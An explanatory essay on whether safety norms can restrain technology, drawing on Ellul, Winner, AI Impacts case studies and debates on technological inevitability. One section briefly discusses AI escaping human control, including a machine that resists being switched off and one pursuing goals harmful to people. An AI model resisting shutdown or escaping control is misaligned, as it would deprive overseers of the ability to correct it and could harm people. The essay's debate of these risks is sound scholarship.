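# Can safety norms constrain technological development against economic and military pressure?

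## What would it mean for a safety norm to constrain a technology?

A safety norm is a shared standard that requires the developers of a technology to avoid or limit some danger. Such norms exist for nuclear reactors, experiments on human volunteers, weapons, drugs and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Developers also face competitive pressure. A firm that holds back may lose money or market share to a rival that does not, and a state that holds back may lose security. Philosophers and historians of technology have long disputed whether norms can prevail against that pressure. The French thinker Jacques Ellul argued in the 1950s that values cannot direct technology at all. Later writers have collected apparent counterexamples, usually called cases of restraint, in which governments, firms or scientists gave up something they could have pursued and had reason to want.

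A technology may be missing because a norm blocked it or because nobody could make it work, so whether a technology exists does not settle whether safety norms can constrain development.

### Who holds a norm, and what breaking it costs

Values are convictions that members of the public share about what nobody should do. No agency enforces them, and no written rules define them. Someone who violates them may lose friends, customers or votes, but only if the public finds out.

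Professional commitments are shared by the members of an occupation or research field, such as physicians, engineers or climate scientists. Colleagues enforce them by refusing to publish, fund, hire or license anyone who breaks them. Climate scientists long treated research on geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere) as off limits. According to *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of three case studies by the research group AI Impacts, the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and two years later the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold. A norm that rests on the opinion of a small field can be strong and still give way when one prominent member defies it. A company's published safety policy resembles this kind of norm because it was written by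 the people it binds. Unlike a surgeon bound by medical ethics, though, the company can rewrite its policy whenever it likes.

Regulation is a norm that a state has turned into law. It binds people who never agreed to it, and an agency or a court can fine them, refuse a licence, close a plant or send someone to prison. Regulators also have different incentives from developers. AI Impacts notes that the public blames regulators for approving something harmful, but gives them little credit for approving something good and seldom blames them for a wrongful refusal. Regulators therefore have little to gain by yielding to a developer in a hurry.

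In practice, breaking a safety norm can bring several penalties at once. AI Impacts supposes that if Pfizer had deliberately infected volunteers with covid, in defiance of American drug regulators and medical ethics, the company would have faced worse than a fine. It would have lost its standing among physicians and might not have survived. This is a guess about an event that never happened, but it shows how professional and public norms can strengthen a law.

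### What a norm can do, and at which stage

The most direct effect a safety norm can have is to stop a technology. Italy banned all nuclear power by law, but the ban applied only within Italy, and France kept running its reactors.

A norm may only delay the use of a technology. In a human challenge trial, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them, instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. Nobody tested a covid vaccine this way until regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials, and AI Impacts attributes the delay largely to ethical objections.

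Redirection means that a technology is still developed, but with a safer design. The high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s could pitch its rider over the handlebars, and many people refused to ride it. Over the next two decades, a lower model with a chain-driven rear wheel, sold as the "safety bicycle", replaced it.

A norm can also limit how people use a technology without restricting the technology itself. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay on technologies that states and firms delayed or abandoned, Matthijs Maas credits treaties with ending the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War, but farmers still seed clouds for rain.

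These examples also involve different stages of a technology's life. Research is finding out whether something is possible, development is turning the finding into a working product, deployment is putting the product into service, and use is what people then do with it. The taboo on geoengineering acted on research, Italy's ban on deployment, and the weather treaties on use.

Limiting one stage of a technology can also slow another. As a rule, the cost of making a thing falls by a constant fraction each time the total quantity produced doubles. If that fraction is 20 percent, a technology that regulation holds to a tenth of the output it would otherwise have reached costs about twice as much per unit, since a tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings and 0.8 to the power of 3.3 is a little under a half. AI Impacts reports that nuclear power followed a curve of this general kind until around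 1970, when regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants and, with it, the chance to learn from building them. Limiting deployment therefore slowed development too. With geoengineering, the effect begins even earlier, at the experimental stage. Opponents object that nobody has shown it to be safe, and their opposition to experiments is one reason for that lack of evidence.

Timing is a further difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know little about what it will do to society. By the time they know, so much depends on it that it is hard to change. In *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel describes two ways to cope. Designers can try to foresee the harms and deal with them early,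 or a society can keep a new technology from becoming entrenched for as long as possible and treat its introduction as an experiment. People may lack the foresight that the first approach requires, and under the second, developers must accept a long period in which anyone may still tell them to stop.

### The counterfactual test

A norm constrained a technology only if the actor could have built it, had reason to build it, and would have built it without the norm. For milder effects, the last condition becomes a question of how much sooner the technology would have been built without the norm, or how its design or uses would have differed.

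It can be hard to show that an actor had a reason to build a technology, because a technology can be worth a great deal to the world and very little to anyone able to build it. The reason depends on capturable value, the part of the benefit that the builder can keep. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines its cases as situations in which an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back out of concern for harms that would not have fallen on that actor directly. A firm that drops a chemical process because its own plant might explode is being prudent, and would do the same without a norm. A fine or a ruined reputation would also hurt the firm, but the norm creates that harm, so a firm that holds back for fear of it does count as constrained.

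Compliance alone does not show whether a norm constrains behaviour. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states generally keep their treaties, but warned against concluding much from this because states often sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. Even perfect compliance with such a treaty changes almost nothing. A norm can also constrain people who break it. On a road with a limit of 100 kilometres an hour, every driver may be doing 110, but the limit has still worked if they would otherwise have done 140.

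The covid challenge trials are a manageable case on which to try the test. Researchers could very probably have run them, since they had run at least 60 challenge trials with 25 pathogens between 1970 and 2018. However, preparing a stock of the virus and finding a tolerable dose takes months, and that part of the delay has nothing to do with ethics. Society plainly had a reason to run the trials. AI Impacts estimates that they might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month, with many thousands of lives and billions or even trillions of dollars at stake. Governments also had strong reasons to want the epidemic over. Whether Pfizer or Moderna had a reason is less clear, because demand for vaccines was not about to vanish and a firm could still have sold its doses two months later. But drug companies spend billions of dollars a year on trials and would welcome a quicker method.

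The trials might have been delayed even without the norm. Institutional review boards, the committees that must approve research on human beings, have long been suspicious of deliberate infection, and challenge trials were also rare before covid. The norm probably caused part of the observed wait, and it probably held back governments and public health bodies more clearly than it did manufacturers. Most historical cases are similarly mixed.

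The nuclear-powered aircraft is a weaker example of a safety norm constraining a technology. The United States spent some fifteen years and about a billion dollars on one before cancelling the programme in 1961. Maas attributes the end of such aircraft to cost and concern about risk, and the prospect of a reactor crashing was alarming. But the shielding that the crew needed was too heavy for a useful bomber, and by 1961 long-range missiles could do much of the bomber's job. Given the high cost, the technical failure and a good substitute, the programme would probably have ended even if nobody had worried about radiation.

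The electric car raises a similar doubt. In the 1900s, electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars. Maas says they lost ground because buyers found petrol cars more masculine and better suited to touring. A more mundane explanation is that batteries of the period could not match a tank of petrol.

People also make the opposite mistake. Maas argues in Verfassungsblog that when a state drops a promising weapon, observers tend to conclude that it could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. Abandoned projects leave few records, while failures of arms control are easy to see, so a count of known cases probably understates how often restraint has occurred. High cost can also be the result of a safety norm. AI Impacts holds that safety oversight has raised the cost of building a nuclear plant in the United States by a factor of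 ten. Economists dispute how much of the increase regulation caused, but to the extent that it did, a utility that rejects a reactor as too expensive is responding to a safety norm.

### Technological determinism and its rivals

Even if a case passes the test, a sceptic can reply that one actor's restraint hardly matters because the technology would have come anyway, from another builder or a few years later. This reply draws on technological determinism, a family of views that combine two separate claims in varying proportions. The first is that technology develops by its own logic, and the second is that technology largely shapes society.

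The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), in *Introductory essay*, reject outright the idea that technology changes independently of society and then affects it from outside, which they call a theory of technology. They grant that the idea that technology shapes society, which they call a theory of society, is partly true, because technology does matter to how people live together. Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you the feudal lord and the steam-mill the industrial capitalist, which Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, places at the start of the modern debate, is a claim about society. So is the historian Lynn White's argument that the stirrup brought about feudalism by making mounted combat so effective, and so expensive, that society had to reorganise itself to support a class of knights. Neither claim explains why people developed the technology in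 the first place. MacKenzie and Wajcman also object to White's argument on the grounds that the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England.

The main rival to that idea is the social construction of technology, which holds that the interests and interpretations of social groups decide which design wins. Pinch and Bijker first set out the approach in full in 1984, in *The social construction of facts and artefacts*, with the bicycle as a leading example. Young athletic men saw the high-wheeler as a machine for showing off their nerve, while many women and older riders saw it as dangerous. Pinch and Bijker call this interpretive flexibility, and it led each group to want different changes to the machine. The air tyre began as a cure for vibration, and sporting cyclists scoffed at it until riders on air tyres started winning races. The argument over design died down once the groups had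 come to see the low-wheeled, air-tyred bicycle in much the same way, which constructivists call closure. Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, draw the general lesson that artefacts leave room for several possible designs, so the result could have been different.

Constructivists disagree about how far to push this. In *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, Brey distinguishes a strong version, which does not explain a design's success by how well it works, from a mild one, which counts physical properties alongside social causes. The mild version is more useful here, because testing whether an actor could have built something requires facts about what works.

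Van de Poel describes another position, that technology and society shape each other. People can choose, but past investment, large organisations and economic interests rule out some options, and new technologies have consequences that nobody foresaw. Values also change, so a norm can fail without anyone breaking it. After living with a technology for thirty years, a society may no longer hold the norms it first used to judge it.

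Only the determinist claim that technology follows its own logic bears directly on whether norms can constrain it. If it is true, a norm may change who builds a technology or when, but not whether it gets built. The other claim, about technology's effect on society, could be entirely true and still leave every choice open. It would even strengthen the case for norms, since people have more reason to be careful about a technology that will remake the way they live. For this reason, MacKenzie and Wajcman complain that belief in self-propelled technology takes a vital matter out of politics and leaves people to adapt to whatever comes. The belief may also be self-fulfilling, since a developer who is sure that a rival will build a technology anyway sees little point in holding back. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026)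 opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that, whether or not technology drives history, influential people's belief that it does has real consequences.

Disproving the claim would still not show that norms work. The bicycle could have developed differently, but no one controlled its development. Makers, racers and nervous riders wanted different things, and the safe design won partly because it also proved fast. If the dangerous design had kept winning races, the riders who wanted a safer one would have needed some other way to influence the makers.

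## Why did Jacques Ellul think that values cannot direct technology?

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) taught law and social history in Bordeaux and wrote theology as well as sociology. He published *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* in 1954, and John Wilkinson's English translation, *The Technological Society*, appeared in 1964. The French title means roughly "technique, or the stake of the century". In *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, Hanks and Hanks (2015) explain the stake as a bet that technological progress will turn out best for humanity. Ellul thought it was a bad bet and doubted that people could still withdraw it. He accepted that people hold values and make decisions all day long, but he claimed that their values no longer determine which methods a society adopts.

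### What Ellul meant by technique

In the loosest sense, a technique is any regular method of getting a result, such as striking a flint to make a spark. In *The Technological Society*, Ellul defined modern technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity, at a given stage of development. This includes machines, but also assembly lines, filing systems, teaching methods, advertising campaigns and the ways a police force keeps order.

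According to Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, Ellul thought older societies kept their techniques within limits. People used them in a few areas of life, seldom tried to improve them and rarely passed them on to other communities, so each community could fit them to its own idea of a good life. Ellul thought these limits broke down in the decades around 1800 because five things coincided: long technical experience, a growing population, a suitable economy, a society flexible enough to be rearranged, and a clear intention to apply technique. On this account, human nature did not make the technological society inevitable.

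### How technique grows

Ellul called the first feature of modern technique automatism. Once people can measure the alternatives, the results determine which one they choose. If two lathes cost the same to run, but one makes 40 parts an hour and the other makes 60, a factory manager has nothing left to decide. In Ellul's phrase, the human being becomes "a device for recording effects and results". Most people are content with this, because the methods that perform best in such comparisons also win wars and keep shops stocked.

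Technique also grows by what Ellul called self-augmentation. Each new method creates problems that only further methods can solve, so existing technique largely determines what comes next. For example, cars let people live far from their work. Hanks and Hanks point out that an underground railway no longer makes sense once people live in scattered houses a long way from shops and schools. Planners build more roads instead, which makes it practical to live even further out. Ellul thought individual inventors and planners matter little to this process, since someone else facing the same problem would have reached much the same answer.

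Ellul used "monism" to mean that all these methods form one whole, so nobody can keep the good parts and discard the bad. More productive machines required new ways of selling, then cities full of workers and customers, then town planning and mass entertainment to make the cities bearable. In his best-known example, nuclear energy, he held that researchers had to build the atomic bomb before they could build the power station. But Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, two and a half years before the first bomb test, and the plutonium for that test came from reactors. The bomb preceded the power station because a government at war paid for it first. It is still true, though, that much of the knowledge and material needed for one can be used for the other.

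Finally, universalism means that technique spreads to every country and every part of life. Ellul gave shipping as an example. To attract trade, a port needs docks, cranes and railways that suit the same ships as those at every other port, whatever the local customs. Even artists depend on finance and telecommunications to produce and distribute their work.

### Autonomy from economics, politics and morality

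Ellul concluded from this that technique had become autonomous. Heystee notes that Ellul often wrote as if technique were an agent with plans, but did not mean this literally. Technique exists only in what people and their machines do. Calling it autonomous means that outside forces no longer decide how it develops.

Ellul answered the objection that money directs technology by arguing that economic change follows technical change. Workers moved to the cities, and factory owners grew rich on their labour, but he held that the deeper cause was the technical problem of distributing and consuming what the new machines produced. American nuclear power seems to support his view. Hanks and Hanks recall that Congress capped the industry's liability for accidents in 1957 because the full cost of insurance would have been prohibitive. Without the cap, market prices would have stopped the reactors.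 But Congress could have rejected the cap, so the case shows that political decisions can protect a technology from market pressure, not that technology is also beyond political control.

Ellul held that governments of every ideology end up using the same methods. Lenin, for example, denounced Frederick Taylor's time-and-motion studies before the revolution as a scientific way of sweating workers, but in 1918 he urged Soviet industry to adopt them. Ellul had little hope that voters could direct technology either. To judge a technical question, they would need a full and honest file on it, and few people have time to read one such file, let alone dozens. Officials and engineers know more, but each understands only a fragment of the system.

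People once judged a method by outside standards, such as religion or custom. Ellul believed that technical decisions now exclude such standards, and that efficiency has itself become a standard of right and wrong, so that waste and slowness count as faults wherever they occur. He quoted the politician Jacques Soustelle on the French atomic bomb: since it was possible, it was necessary. Ellul also rejected the idea that whether a machine is good depends on how people use it. In his view, a driver who runs over his neighbour has stopped applying the technique of driving, rather than put it to bad use.

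### A determinist who denied being a fatalist

Readers usually take Ellul for a technological determinist, and the label fits, because he thought that technique develops by its own logic and shapes the rest of society. But he limited the claim to modern societies as a whole, and made it conditional on their members carrying on as they were. In his foreword to the American edition, he named three things that could change the course. A general war might destroy technological society, God might intervene, or a growing number of people might recognise the threat to their personal and spiritual lives and resolve to assert their freedom by upsetting the course of events.

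Ellul was right to reject the word "fatalist", because a fatalist would say that nothing people do can matter. But his second possibility is a problem for his argument, because people who resolve to assert their freedom are acting on a value. If enough of them could change a society's course, then values can direct technology, and the remaining questions are how often they do and how many people it takes. Ellul could answer that schools, employers and advertisers train people to want what technique supplies, so the resolve has to come from outside the system. For him, as a Protestant, it came from faith.

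In a 1980 essay, "The Power of Technique and the Ethics of Non-Power", he called this resolve "non-power" and proposed that people agree not to do everything they are able to do. Non-power is different from weakness because only those who have a power can decline to use it. It also depends on the motive for restraint. Ellul would not have counted a general who gives up one weapon because a cheaper one will do the same job, since that is another technical choice.

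### Winner's three mechanisms

In an introduction to the English edition, Wilkinson remarked that Ellul shows how technique develops without offering causal mechanisms, and that Ellul's concern was whether the description was true. Ellul's account therefore doesn't explain what goes wrong when people try to hold a technology to a norm. The American political theorist Langdon Winner supplied much of that explanation. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) adopted much of Ellul's picture but insisted that no occult force was at work. He wrote that there is still somebody at the wheel, though the relation between driver and car is not what people suppose.

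One of his mechanisms is technological drift, in which many separate innovations interact and change a society in ways that nobody chose. Winner took his best example from Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Lapps (now usually called the Skolt Sámi), reindeer herders in Finland who took up snowmobiles in the 1960s. The machines made the annual roundup much faster. But the herders no longer spent the winter close to their animals, which went half wild, and the herds shrank, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Families that could not afford to buy and run a snowmobile sold their stock. Within a few years a community of near equals had a class of winners and a class of losers, a result that none of the herders had chosen when they took up the snowmobile.

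Drift is a problem for safety norms because the people who would have demanded a norm do not know they need one. Winner observed that by the time they organise, they can ask only for compensation. This is the Collingridge dilemma from the point of view of the people harmed. But Winner did not think that ignorance explained everything. Anyone could have predicted, for example, that cities would get noisier. He argued that modern societies partly want the surprises because they expect most of them to be pleasant, so nobody plans to prevent the unpleasant ones.

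The technological imperative begins after people have chosen to use a technology. A technology works only if people rearrange its surroundings to suit it, so those who want the result must also supply everything the technology needs. Winner quoted the historian David Landes on the industrial revolution, in which textile machines needed steam engines, the engines needed coal and iron, iron-making needed more coal, and the need to move all of this helped bring in the railway and the steamship. A society that runs its homes and hospitals on electricity must have power stations, and an opponent of the next one will strike most people as malicious, stupid or mad. A safety norm that might have prevailed before the first power station was built is much less likely to prevail once people depend on electricity.

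Winner coined the term "reverse adaptation" for the way people adjust their ends to fit the means they have. For example, American schools wanted pupils to write well, but colleges selected applicants by machine-marked tests that could not measure writing. By the 1970s, officials at the testing organisation feared that teachers would stop requiring pupils to write. Large organisations do this deliberately. After the moon landings, NASA needed a new purpose to justify keeping its people and equipment together, so it proposed a space shuttle, missions to the planets and colonies in space. Firms create demand for what they can already make. They also gain control of the agencies that regulate them, which Winner thought was so common in American industry that it no longer surprised anyone.

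If Winner was right, regulation is a weaker safety norm than it looks, because the regulator may come to serve the developer. AI Impacts took nearly the opposite view, that regulators have little to gain by yielding to developers. Each description fits some agencies. Winner's examples, which include railways, oil companies and food additives, illustrate his point but don't show how common such capture is. But an investigator can check whether a particular agency has been captured, which is harder to do for technique in general.

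### What would count against Ellul?

Hanks and Hanks consider the objection that the environmental movement's success seems to show that technology can be controlled. Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring*, her book on pesticides, in 1962, and within about a decade the United States had an Environmental Protection Agency and strong laws on clean air and water. They answer on Ellul's behalf that he never denied such victories. Particular technologies could have turned out differently, but they arise within a larger system that no group controls, and a movement can win its case without changing the system's general direction.

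This is a fair reading of Ellul, but it opens him to the charge that his thesis cannot be tested. On this reading, any success a norm has is local, and even a very long success is only a delay. Japan gave up most of its firearms for some two centuries and began making them again in the nineteenth century, when foreign powers threatened it. Hanks and Hanks cite the episode as a sign of the tendency towards technical progress. They also concede that technological societies make many inefficient products, and suggest that efficiency is the value people use to justify technology, whether or not a given product is efficient. With these allowances, it is hard to say what evidence would show that Ellul was wrong.

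Ellul's best reply is that he was describing a trend, which exceptions do not refute. A country's population can be ageing even though babies are born every day. But a demographer can say what average age would prove the claim false, and Ellul gave no comparable test. His defenders could supply a rough one. Suppose a well-informed government or profession could use a method that is better by its own measure and that its rivals already use, but refuses on moral grounds alone. Ellul should predict that the refusal will last no longer than a generation or so. Several long refusals by prosperous governments or professions in full contact with their rivals would count heavily against him, as would historians' evidence that designers often had a real choice between workable alternatives.

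The words "by its own measure" matter here because a method can be efficient only for some purpose. Power from a coal plant, for example, is cheaper if nobody counts the lakes killed by acid rain. Whether to count them is a value judgement, and someone has to make it before the automatic choice that Ellul described can begin. Ellul could reply that people tend to count whatever is easy to count and gradually forget the rest, as Winner found in the schools. That is plausible, but it describes a bad habit that institutions have sometimes broken.

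Ellul's definition of technique is also a problem because it is so broad. Winner reports that social scientists, who like precise and measurable terms, treat the concept as an example of what goes wrong without them. *The Technological System*, a chapter in a recent book on Ellul, extends technique to organisational practices and even to the mindsets behind them. On that reading, a licensing agency and a treaty with inspectors are both technique. A value has little power over developers without an organisation behind it, but once it has one, it becomes technique too. The claim that values cannot direct technique is then true by definition, so it is no evidence about whether a safety norm will work.

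Ellul would answer that something is lost when a value becomes a procedure. In the case of acid rain, campaigners said that it was wrong to poison the lakes downwind. Engineers and economists turned this into a limit on sulphur dioxide emissions, scrubbers to clean the smoke and a market in permits. Hanks and Hanks cite the scrubbers and permits as examples of using technology to address a problem that technology created. The question of whether people needed so much electricity was lost in the process. Ellul was right to notice such losses, and one can check for them by comparing what campaigners asked for with what the law requires.

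Even so, American power stations now emit less than a tenth of the sulphur dioxide they emitted in 1990. Cheap natural gas accounts for part of the fall, but many owners would not have fitted scrubbers without pressure from the law, and to that extent the norm constrained them. People who hoped for a simpler way of life may fairly feel that technique won, but safety norms usually aim at results like the recovery of the lakes, and the law did better by that measure.

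Safety norms may still last only when somebody turns them into engineering procedures. For example, most engineers who follow a boiler code do so because inspectors and insurers insist, not because they are thinking about the explosions that led to it. Unlike a vague ideal, a procedure is easy to check, a newcomer can carry it out without sharing the conviction behind it, and its cost becomes an ordinary expense that competitors also bear.

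But a norm can become a procedure without becoming efficient. Medical researchers must obtain informed consent, and they do it with forms and committees that Ellul would have recognised as technique. The rule still slows their work, and the profession accepts the delay for the sake of the patients. Ellul's strongest answer is that a committee which weighs risks against benefits in numbers has already accepted a standard that will eventually favour the faster method. Supporters of covid challenge trials did argue this way, by estimating how many lives the trials would save. Yet the consent requirement has survived several decades of such calculations, and the people who wrote the procedures must have cared about consent before they wrote them.

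### Does Ellul show that AI is already out of control?

Heystee applies Ellul to the current fear that an artificial intelligence might escape human control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue goals that harm them, and the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, has issued similar warnings. Heystee calls a technology out of control if it runs counter to human interests or purposes and there is no obvious way to make it serve them again. Heystee argues that technology already meets this definition, because the technological society pursues efficiency rather than human ends. On this view, Bostrom and the Center are wrong to look for the danger in a particular machine, to assume that people can still steer AI development, and to place the loss of control in the future.

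Part of this follows from Ellul, because if nobody directs technical development as a whole, nobody directs AI development. But Heystee's definition also requires a conflict with human interests or purposes, and Heystee says that technique absorbs people's purposes, so that they take part willingly. Showing a conflict would require knowing what people would want if technique had not shaped them, and Ellul's sociology offers no way to find out.

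The first alleged mistake does not look like a mistake either. A society that drifts and a machine that resists being switched off are different dangers, and a person can worry about both. Heystee grants that the case for worrying about rogue machines seems reasonable, and objects mainly that this worry may distract people from the present.

The claim about steering matters most for safety norms. Heystee expects calls to pause AI research to achieve little, arguing that developers are responding to technical problems, such as having too much data to handle without programs that recognise images and process language. This argument leaves out the money that companies hope to make from such programs, and competition explains their haste at least as well. As Heystee acknowledges, the Center for AI Safety itself gives that explanation, so it hardly assumes that developers steer freely. Heystee's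 prediction is also stronger than Ellul allows. Heystee concedes in a footnote that enough individuals making a stand could change a society's direction, and in AI the number needed might be small, since a few companies decide whether to train the most capable models.

Ellul's premises make Bostrom's warning more pressing. If people can no longer refuse a technology once it becomes possible, they will probably build a dangerous machine if they can.

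## Is the course of technology fixed, whatever people decide?

Ellul's conclusion has a modern counterpart that rests on economics. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already roughly settled the future of civilisation, and that humanity will develop about the same technologies, in about the same order, whatever anyone chooses now. They compare this to a stream that reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. The three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They think someone will build AI that replaces workers altogether, whether or not Mechanize does.

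### What the argument consists of

The essay makes several claims. Inventions depend on earlier ones, so nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses. Inventors who have never heard of each other come up with the same idea, and societies with no contact develop similar tools and institutions. If a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, somebody will build it, and bans or regulations can only delay it.

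Inventions clearly depend on earlier ones. Asterisk's *the universal tech tree* describes a project to place all major inventions on a timeline and draw the links between them, including one between the revolver, which dates from the 1500s, and the movie camera. But these links leave people a lot of room for choice. Having lenses did not force anyone to build a telescope, and two inventions on separate branches can arrive in either order. *Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025), a reply to the essay, gives the example of computer attack and defence. Both need computers, but Drago sees no reason in principle why the tools for attack have to come first.

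If independent invention is common, one inventor's refusal will make little difference, because someone else will soon invent the same thing. But this doesn't show what would happen if every inventor refused. To show that, Barnett and colleagues need their claim about overwhelming advantages. That claim is about competition, so it could be true even if every invention in history had only one inventor.

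The essay concedes that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. But if they can delay one technology and leave another alone, they can change which comes first, so the order is not fixed. The essay also urges readers to speed up full automation because its benefits would be so large, which makes sense only if people can affect when it arrives.

### How often do inventors converge?

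Barnett and colleagues give examples of inventions that two people made at nearly the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that smelters still use to make aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

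Sociologists have collected cases of independent discovery of the same thing for a century. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 in 1922, and the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton later merged their list with others to reach 1,546. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1963) drew the usual conclusion, that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Norms can affect how much attention investigators give a problem, as the taboo on geoengineering did.

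The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list of examples cannot show how often people independently make the same discovery, because nobody compiles a matching list of ideas that only one person had. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* gives his tentative estimate that 2 to 3 percent of scientific discoveries are simultaneous, and that a given invention has perhaps an 8 percent chance of a second, independent inventor within the next decade.

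For a rough calculation from these figures, suppose that every possible discovery attracts independent finders at random, at the same average rate, during the short period before publication leads others to stop looking. Under this assumption, known as a Poisson model, the share of discoveries made by two or more finders, out of all those made, is about half the average number of finders per possible discovery, as long as that average is small. A share of 2.5 percent then implies an average of 0.05 finders, so about 95 percent of the discoveries within reach in that period had no finder. Most of them might still be found later, but on these numbers the search is slow and patchy.

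Discoveries are probably not all equally easy to find, though. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that had independently displaced the same earlier work in later citations. They concluded that breakthroughs tend to come in multiples, as Merton thought, but that the number of duplicates varies far more than a Poisson model predicts. Two papers can displace the same predecessor without containing the same discovery, so the method may overstate convergence. Clancy's estimate may understate it, because researchers who learn that a rival has beaten them often drop the work. The most likely explanation for both results is that some discoveries attract many researchers and would be made soon in any case, while many others depend on who happens to look.

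*Progression of the Inevitable*, which made much the same case earlier, adds that some measures of progress stay on a steady path despite attempts to shift them. Its example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. But some of that steadiness was deliberate, because chip makers planned their research to keep to that schedule and for years published joint roadmaps for doing so.

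The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2001), in *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, thinks that listing discoveries made independently by several people addresses the wrong question. Someone else might have made the light bulb without Edison, but all of Edison's rivals drew on the same Western knowledge of electricity. Mokyr doubts that other civilisations would have acquired that knowledge, and concludes that without the West humanity would probably never have seen digital computers, antibiotics or nuclear reactors. His conclusion cannot be tested, and it matters less now that researchers in most countries read the same journals. A safety norm can still act at two later steps that Mokyr describes, when a society turns its knowledge into techniques and when it selects among them according to its own preferences.

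### What isolated societies left unbuilt

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigation, cities on a grid, currency, hereditary nobles and officials who collected taxes. Barnett and colleagues infer from such similarities that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which every society facing it will eventually find.

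Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts, but Drago objects that people can push handcarts, and that the Incas kept llamas but used them only to carry loads. The llamas are a weak example, since Inca roads often climbed mountains by steps. The Maya are a better example, since they built a raised, almost perfectly straight limestone road for more than sixty miles across the flat country of Yucatán, and as far as anyone knows they never used wheels on it. This damages the essay's argument, which lists the wheel among the things that separate civilisations developed. But it is not a case of restraint, since there is no sign that anyone rejected the cart on principle.

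Inventions don't always arrive soon after they become possible. Maas notes in Verfassungsblog that people had been weaving for some five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. It lets a weaver send the thread across a wide loom by jerking a cord, and it needed no material that earlier weavers lacked. A modern example supports Barnett and colleagues, who estimate that enough computing power to train the language model GPT-4 became available around 2020. OpenAI trained it in 2022. But Drago attributes the speed partly to decisions that weren't driven by profit. For instance, Google published the design that such models depend on, and OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donors.

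In *No True Scotland*, Maas finds none of the usual ways of separating premodern societies from modern ones convincing. A determinist would need such a distinction to dismiss the older cases as premodern. Defining a civilisation as a society with monuments, roads and a standing army makes it circular to say that all civilisations converged on them. Cahokia, near the Mississippi, became a large and hierarchical society without writing. Farmers in Neolithic Britain, who had no cities, built Silbury Hill, a mound as large as the smaller pyramids at Giza.

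The economist Robert Heilbroner had a better reason to treat modern societies separately. He argued that capitalism makes technical change easier to predict. Maas answers that premodern economies also innovated, and that historians still disagree about which earlier inventions the Industrial Revolution needed. This is a good reason to admit the older cases as evidence, but they should probably count for less, because a society with few rivals could keep an unusual method for centuries, while a firm today usually learns of a competitor's better method quickly and loses money if it ignores it.

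### Choices between workable designs

Historians have also found real choices between workable designs in industrial societies. The best-known case is Pinch and Bijker's study of the bicycle. Harry Lawson offered an early safety bicycle in 1879, but it sold badly, and the high-wheeler remained popular well into the 1880s. A determinist can fairly say that the better design won in the end and that most bicycles have followed it since, but the delay mattered to riders who were thrown over the handlebars in the meantime.

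David Noble's history *Forces of Production* (1984) describes a choice with a less obvious winner. After the Second World War, American engineers had two ways to automate the machine tools that cut metal parts. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape, which then guided the machine to make copies. With numerical control, a programmer calculated the movements from a drawing, and the machinist mainly tended the machine. General Electric had a working record-playback system by the late 1940s, but numerical control won. The US Air Force paid for its development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and then bought more than a hundred of the machines for its contractors. Noble argued that managers also liked numerical control because it moved knowledge of the work and control over its pace from the shop floor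 to the office.

Numerical control had technical advantages too. It could cut the complicated curved surfaces of aircraft parts, which a machinist could hardly produce by hand, and a programmer could change a part's design without having someone make the part again. Aircraft plants would therefore probably have chosen it over record-playback whatever managers thought of their workers. In small workshops making simpler parts, record-playback was cheaper and might have lasted if anyone had spent comparable sums on improving it.

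Clancy's *Are Technologies Inevitable?* describes this pattern in general terms. A few options get an early lead, often by accident, and the lead then tends to grow. Many other options are never tried, because inventors make new things by combining old ones, and a hundred components can form about 10<sup>30</sup> different sets. But most of those sets are useless, and people can discover the same regularities in nature by many routes. Clancy concludes that policy can probably change the timing, sequence and details of technologies a lot, but that the major kinds will tend to appear eventually.

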